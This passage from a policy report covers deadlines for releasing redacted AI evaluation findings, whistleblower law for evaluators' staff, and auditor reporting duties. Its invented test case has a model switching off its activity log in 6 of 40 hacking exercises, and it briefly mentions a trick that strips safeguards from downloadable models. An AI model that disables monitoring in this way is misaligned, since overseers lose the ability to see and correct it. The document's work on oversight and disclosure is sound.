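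Reporting may have improved a little since. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 data, though the two counts used different methods. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the agency had fined nobody in the previous five years. Two lawyers told Al-Faruque that sponsors sometimes forget the deadline or don't know about it. The lawyers recommend that clients certify for more time if they can. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

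The most important difference from software is probably who holds the information. Project Zero has the details of a flaw and can publish them even if the vendor does nothing. A drug company holds its own trial results, so the public doesn't see them unless the company acts. An AI evaluator is in between, because it has the finding but needs the developer's permission to publish and wants to be invited back. It would be safer to give a regulator a copy of the finding at the start, with instructions to publish it on the deadline unless a reviewer has granted an extension.

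### How the danger changes with time

Different redactions need different deadlines, because some information becomes harmless within weeks and some never does. The periods below are starting points for a contract.

| Finding | How its danger changes | Release rule | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that someone can patch | Falls as users install the fix, but attackers may find the flaw first | 60 days after the evaluator reports it to whoever can fix it | The details come out |
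| A training secret | Fades as rivals catch up | 12 months, with one six-month extension if a vetted reviewer agrees | The secret comes out |
| A biological method | Lasts, and may grow as equipment gets cheaper | No release date, but experts review it every two years and publish their decision | The method stays sealed |
| An embarrassing result with no hazard | There is none | In the report itself, after two weeks for factual corrections | The result comes out |

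A short limit gets patchable flaws fixed faster, but perhaps less well. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* is an economic model of this choice that starts from the fact that the length of the protected period affects both the speed and the quality of a fix. Some flaws need longer than 60 days, and Anthropic agrees on separate timelines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard.

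A release deadline is wrong if no fix can reach the people at risk. If an evaluator finds a trick that removes the safeguards from a model anyone can download, the developer can fix the next version, but people will still have copies of the old one. If the trick gives those people serious help with a weapon, the evaluator should treat it like a biological method.

The twelve-month limit for training secrets is partly a guess. Anthropic now replaces its models within months, so its closest rivals would probably learn little from year-old details. Weaker developers might learn more, and a method that speeds up AI research in general could stay valuable for years, so the rule allows an extension. Under this rule, most of what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment would become public by the end of 2027, or by mid-2028 with an extension. A forecast of a model's test scores could become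 public sooner, once the model is on sale and anyone can measure the scores.

Instructions for making a pathogen may work just as well in ten years, so a release date only postpones the harm. If release were the default, an official could also cause a disaster by forgetting to renew a restriction. Regular review is still worthwhile because experts change their minds, as the biosecurity board did within months about the bird flu papers.

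A developer has no good claim to delay the release of a merely embarrassing result, even briefly. Developers will be tempted to call such results trade secrets to delay their release by a year. The evaluator should therefore classify each sentence separately, and a reviewer should settle disputes within a couple of weeks.

### A timeline for the forty hacking exercises

The timeline below applies these rules to the three cuts in the invented evaluation: the page on office software, the computing costs and the three sentences about the activity log. In it, the evaluator wrongly accepts the developer's claim that all three sentences reveal a weakness the developer needs time to repair, although only one of them describes the developer's monitoring.

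| Date | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | The evaluator sends its draft to the developer, reports the office flaw to its vendor and gives a regulator a copy of everything. Every clock starts. | Nothing |
| March 8 | The evaluator publishes an early notice about the office software. | The vendor, the product and the release date |
| March 15 | The developer's time for factual corrections ends. | Nothing new |
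| March 31 | The developer releases the model and the evaluator publishes its report. | The conclusions, and three gaps with a release date for each |
| April 30 | The 60-day limit ends. | How the office flaw works, and that the model switched off its log in 6 of 40 exercises |
| March 1, 2028 | The 12-month limit ends. | The computing costs and the evaluator's first draft |

Customers who bought the model in April didn't know about the log when they bought it. If the evaluator had classified the three sentences correctly, two of them would have been in the report on March 31. The deadline limited the damage from the mistake to a month.

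Softened wording takes longer to discover than redactions do. If the evaluator changed "serious" to "notable" after a call with the developer, the change didn't trigger a release deadline, because nothing was redacted. Readers can discover it only because this contract also schedules the release of the first draft, minus any passages that are still dangerous. The evaluator should publish its reasons for each change alongside the draft, or readers may mistake honest corrections for softening.

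By March 2028 the developer may have replaced the model, and customers and regulators will have long since made their decisions about it. The comparison can still help readers decide how far to trust the evaluator's next report, and an evaluator that knows its draft will come out may be slower to give way on a call. But a regulator that wants to use the original wording in deciding whether to intervene in the release has to read its own copy of the draft before March 31, 2027.

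## Reporting channels for evaluators' staff

A release deadline applies only to what someone has written down. Suppose a researcher at the invented evaluator noticed that the model had switched off its activity log in 6 of the 40 hacking exercises. The developer blamed a faulty machine, and the researcher's manager told her not to write up the finding. The evaluator's retained records may include the transcripts, but she may be the only person who would tell an inspector which ones to open.

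Staff can also explain why a report's wording was softened. Two drafts may show only that "serious" became "notable", but someone who was on the call with the developer can add that the developer offered no new evidence and mentioned the evaluator's access for next year.

A *protected disclosure* is a report of wrongdoing that the law shields from retaliation and from confidentiality contracts. A researcher at an evaluator needs protection from both the evaluator, which can fire her, and the developer, which can sue her for breaking its confidentiality agreement or press the evaluator to reassign her. After Carl Bass, a partner at Arthur Andersen, objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron work in 2001.

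### One researcher under four laws

In the test case, the researcher works for the evaluator and has signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer. She saw that the three sentences about the log had been removed from the report. The developer then wrote in its own report on the model that outside tests support its claim that it notices misuse. She wants to tell a public authority about this.

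California's SB 53 protects a "covered employee", which the state's labor code, as published by FindLaw, defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That describes the job of an evaluator's employee well, and the definition doesn't specify who must employ her. The section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) bars developers from making contracts that prevent a covered employee from reporting certain dangers and violations to the attorney general or a federal authority. Read literally, this would cover a developer's agreement with an evaluator's employee.

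A court would probably read it more narrowly. The same section requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, for example by posting notices in their workplaces, which suggests that legislators had the developers' staff in mind. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly's privacy committee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that evaluation providers get no protection from retaliation.

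That conclusion seems right about the developer but too pessimistic about her own employer. California's general whistleblower law applies to all employers, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide, notes that the law covers reports about wrongdoing by third parties. If the evaluator fired her for telling the attorney general that the developer had broken SB 53, she could probably sue the evaluator.

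Illinois copied California's definition, but it also amended its general Whistleblower Act. From January 1, 2027, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of the AI act. Most of the older protections cover only the employer's own activities, but the new clause doesn't have this limit. *Public Act 103-0867* defines an "employer" as any organisation with at least one employee in the state, so an evaluator with an Illinois office would have to comply. The new clause also doesn't restrict who may receive the disclosure, though courts may still do so. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

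The researcher would be best off in Europe. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, and it covers breaches at "another organisation" that they deal with through their work. Where relevant, its protections extend to the whistleblower's employer, so the developer couldn't lawfully punish the evaluator for the researcher's report either. A disclosure also doesn't violate a confidentiality agreement if the person making it reasonably believes it is necessary to reveal a breach.

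The directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. In an overview for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch warn that national laws may lag behind. They also explain that EU law must govern a person's working relationship for the directive to apply. That would exclude most staff of an evaluator based in California.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation by their employer, defined as whoever pays them for work. An evaluator therefore couldn't retaliate against a researcher on its staff for reporting a violation, apparently even one by another company. The ban wouldn't apply to the developer whose model she tests, because the developer doesn't pay her. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*,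 call this a gap that leaves out some of the best-placed witnesses, and give selective reporting of test results as an example of what such witnesses might see.

| Law | Protection from the evaluator | Protection from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably, if she reports a suspected violation of law | Probably none |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Yes, if the evaluator has staff there and she reports a violation of the AI act | Probably none |
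| European Union | Yes, if EU law governs her work and she reports a breach of EU law | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Proposed federal act | Probably | None |

Two federal rules give an evaluator's employee some protection from the developer. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, she isn't liable under trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The act doesn't expressly rule out a claim for breach of contract. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. She could rely on it if she thought the developer was misleading investors.

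### Whether softening is a reportable wrong

None of the four makes it an offence for an evaluator to soften its own report. The state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk apply only to developers, so an evaluator that changes "serious" to "notable" doesn't break them. The developer may break them if it then relies on the milder wording.

In the test case, the developer already knew from the draft that its monitoring had failed in six exercises when it cited outside tests as support, so that statement could be materially misleading. The developer would answer that it had relied in good faith on the evaluator's final wording, and both states exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The researcher could weaken this defence by testifying that the developer had asked for that wording.

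The model's conduct might be reportable too. California and Illinois both count it as a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit this behaviour are exempt, but the 40 exercises tested hacking. If the conduct qualifies, the developer must report it to the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in Illinois, and staff can report a failure to do so as a violation. A lawyer could easily dispute whether switching off a log meets the definition.

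A covered employee can also report a danger when nobody has broken the law, but the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. LawAI worries that such a high, hard-to-calculate threshold will deter people from reporting. The federal bill sets no numerical threshold and covers any failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, but Gitau and colleagues object that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In the test case, the developer could say that it had replaced the machine.

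The EU directive is broader because it also covers attempts to conceal a breach and acts that defeat the purpose of a rule. The researcher would have a fairly strong case if the developer left the log out of the model report it must give the AI Office, but she might have no case if it gave the AI Office everything and cut material only from a report that no law required.

Legislators could make it unlawful to knowingly publish a false redaction statement. An evaluator's employee could then report a violation without having to predict whether a model will kill more than 50 people. For example, she might know that three sentences were removed from a report that states "nothing was withheld".

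### Contractors' employees after Lawson v. FMR

Finance had the same gap between the people who see wrongdoing and the people the law protects. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. Lawson raised concerns about how the managers accounted for costs, and Zang about a draft SEC filing, and both alleged that their employers retaliated.

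The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars public companies and their contractors from retaliating against "an employee" who reports suspected fraud, but doesn't specify whose employee. In 2014, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in Lawson v. FMR that the act also protects contractors' employees. The case involved mutual funds, where almost everyone in a position to see fraud works for a contractor. The dissenters warned that the ruling might let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company.

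Gitau and colleagues want Congress to settle the question for AI in advance. One definition they suggest would cover anyone a company has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. This largely answers the dissenters' objection, because a babysitter has no such agreement. Gitau and colleagues would also extend the ban on retaliation to any company whose contract lets it influence the person's work, including the developer in the test case.

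Some evaluators' staff may already have protection under Lawson. Meta and Google's parent company are publicly traded, so their contractors can't retaliate against an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is fraud on shareholders. It is less clear whether an evaluator such as METR, which takes no money from AI companies, counts as a contractor. The ruling also concerned retaliation by the contractor, so it would protect staff more from the evaluator than from the developer.

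### The auditor's duty to report

Whistleblower laws give people permission to report. Financial auditors sometimes have a duty. Since 1995, section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act has set out what an auditor must do on finding signs of an illegal act at a listed company:

1. The auditor works out whether the act is likely to have happened, tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
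2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, management hasn't dealt with it, and the auditor expects to have to qualify its opinion or resign, the auditor reports to the full board.
3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, the auditor must give the SEC its own report within another business day, even if it resigns.

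Investors and the company can't sue the auditor over what it wrote in that report.

The EU's 2014 audit regulation requires auditors to go to the authorities sooner. If the auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer suspects fraud and the company doesn't investigate when asked, the auditor must inform the authorities. The auditor must also promptly report material breaches of the laws that govern the company's business. An auditor who reports in good faith doesn't breach any contractual duty of confidentiality.

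If an auditor is only permitted to report, it has to choose to damage its relationship with the client, and the client can ask it not to. A legal duty to report lets the auditor answer that staying silent would break the law. But the duty also gives people a reason not to look too closely, because they can't be blamed for failing to report what they never found.

American auditors have seldom used section 10A. The Government Accountability Office counted 29 reports to the SEC from the law's start to May 2003. Auditors signed tens of thousands of opinions on listed companies in that period, which included Enron's collapse. The low count may partly reflect success, since a company that knows its auditor must go to the SEC has good reason to fix the problem at step 1. It may also mean that auditors avoided reaching the conclusions that would trigger the duty.

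A lower threshold for reporting can overwhelm investigators. Banks must report transactions they merely find suspicious, and they face penalties if they don't. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, far more than investigators could follow up.

An evaluator's duty to notify a regulator could depend on facts that are easy to check. The duty would apply if a finding that the evaluator had graded "significant" or "critical" was missing from the published report or softened in it, and neither the redaction log nor any recorded evidence explained the change. The developer could first have five business days to agree to restore the finding or log the change.

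This duty would help an honest evaluator resist a developer's pressure to cut something from a report. It would do little if the evaluator had agreed to the cut, because the evaluator would then have a reason to hide it. Staff would still need permission to report independently of the evaluator.

### How often insiders speak, and what it costs them

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In later work, the same economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, so most potential witnesses don't notice anything or stay silent.

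Employees have reason to stay silent. In 82% of the cases in which the employee was named, the whistleblower reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The proposed AI bill offers no such reward, though it would entitle someone who proved retaliation to double their lost wages.

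These figures come from accounting fraud at companies with thousands of employees. An evaluator's team may have five people, and under METR's confidentiality rules only they can see the model's outputs. If an anonymous report describes one of those outputs, the developer can narrow the source to those five people.

Evaluators' staff also risk different losses than developers' staff do. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put equity at 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic, so a developer's employee can risk a lot of money by speaking out. An evaluator's researcher may hold no shares but may hope to work for one of the few leading developers. A court can order the evaluator to reinstate her, but it can't easily make other companies hire her. Fines won't deter large developers either. LawAI gives the maximum under California's labor code as $10,000 per violation, which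 is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

### Reports that point to a file

A whistleblower can reveal a cut without copying the dangerous material. The researcher's report to a regulator could read:

> In the draft of March 1, the last paragraph of section 5 described how the model treated its activity log. The report published on March 31 omits that paragraph. The evidence is in the transcripts of runs 7, 12, 18, 23, 31 and 36, in the evaluator's project folder. I know of no evidence that justified the cut.

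An attacker who stole this message would learn very little. The regulator could compare the report with its own copy of the draft, or it could order the evaluator to preserve the six transcripts, then send someone to read them on site. If the evaluator had published a hash of the draft, the researcher could include the hash in the message too.

Ordinary advice to whistleblowers can be dangerous when the evidence itself is hazardous. Koivula and Koch suggest that people who need to preserve evidence photograph it with a personal device whose Wi-Fi is off, because an employer may detect a screenshot. That is sensible for a memo about the activity log, but photographing instructions for making a pathogen would put a copy on a phone that could be lost or hacked. A staff member who finds such instructions should record only the file's name, location and hash.

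According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's AI Office runs a reporting tool for people "professionally connected" to model providers and lets them stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, had some input into the channel's policies. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says that three designated staff receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. People outside the EU can use the channel but get no EU protection from retaliation.

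Those arrangements protect the whistleblower's identity, but a report about pathogens also needs a reader cleared to handle the science. American intelligence staff can take an urgent concern involving classified information to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. An AI law could similarly name a few cleared officials to receive biological and chemical findings and let everything else go through the ordinary channel.

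A researcher who isn't sure that anything is wrong can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to ask experts questions anonymously, without giving confidential details. Psst, another service that Koivula and Koch describe, stores encrypted information and can wait to contact the person who submitted it until someone else raises a similar concern. This could suit a small team in which two people share the same doubt but neither wants to go first. If their concern involves a hazardous file, they should still deposit only a pointer to it.

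Going public is riskier for everyone. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects it. The EU directive protects it in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act within three months (six in complex cases), when the public faces imminent danger, or when the authority may be colluding with the offender. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the United States, but would not protect disclosures of classified information.

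The law could let evaluators' staff disclose that a finding was cut from a report under looser rules than those for disclosing the finding itself. If a researcher told a regulator about a cut and the regulator hadn't acted after, say, 30 days, she could publish one sentence stating that the evaluator's report omits a finding about the model's monitoring. She could publish the finding itself only after a cleared reviewer had confirmed that it was safe to release. Three months would be too long to wait before publishing the one-sentence notice, because customers would already be using the model.

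### False alarms and lost access

Staff will sometimes be wrong. The researcher may not know that an engineer found a real fault in the test machine, or that the developer showed her manager data explaining the six runs. If her accusation reached the press, it could damage an evaluator that had only corrected a mistake.

Suppose evaluators drop 100 findings in a year, 90 for good reasons and 10 improperly. If their staff report 6 of the improper omissions and 5 of the proper ones, nearly half of the 11 reports would be false alarms, but an official who spent two days on each could check them all in about a month. Since the checks are private, a mistaken report would do little harm. An evaluator could prevent many of these mistakes by showing everyone on the team its recorded reason for dropping each finding.

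Research on other industries suggests that whistleblowers aren't especially rash. Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello (2010) interviewed people who had exposed fraud by drug companies, and 18 of the 22 insiders among them had first tried to fix the problem internally. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when court rulings strengthened the financial incentives for whistleblowers, employees filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If the extra cases had mostly been frivolous, that share should have fallen.

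A stronger objection is that reporting channels could reduce evaluators' access. Developers mostly grant access voluntarily, and they could decide that every researcher with a right to report is a possible leak. They might then allow only supervised visits without notes, or choose evaluators whose staff have weaker legal rights to report. An evaluator could miss more findings because of these restrictions than its staff would ever report.

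A right to report that covers staff at every evaluator would at least stop developers from picking the most discreet evaluator. It would work better where the law also requires outside scrutiny, as Illinois will when its audit requirement starts in 2028, because developers couldn't respond by refusing all evaluators. However, Illinois lets developers impose confidentiality rules on auditors, with no express exception for an auditor's employee who wants to contact the attorney general.

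Evaluators can ask for contractual protections without waiting for legislation. One clause could state that nothing in the contract prevents their staff from confidentially reporting a suspected violation or a serious danger to a public authority, and another could bar the developer from asking for the removal of anyone who does. The developer can reasonably require that such reports identify hazardous files rather than copy them.
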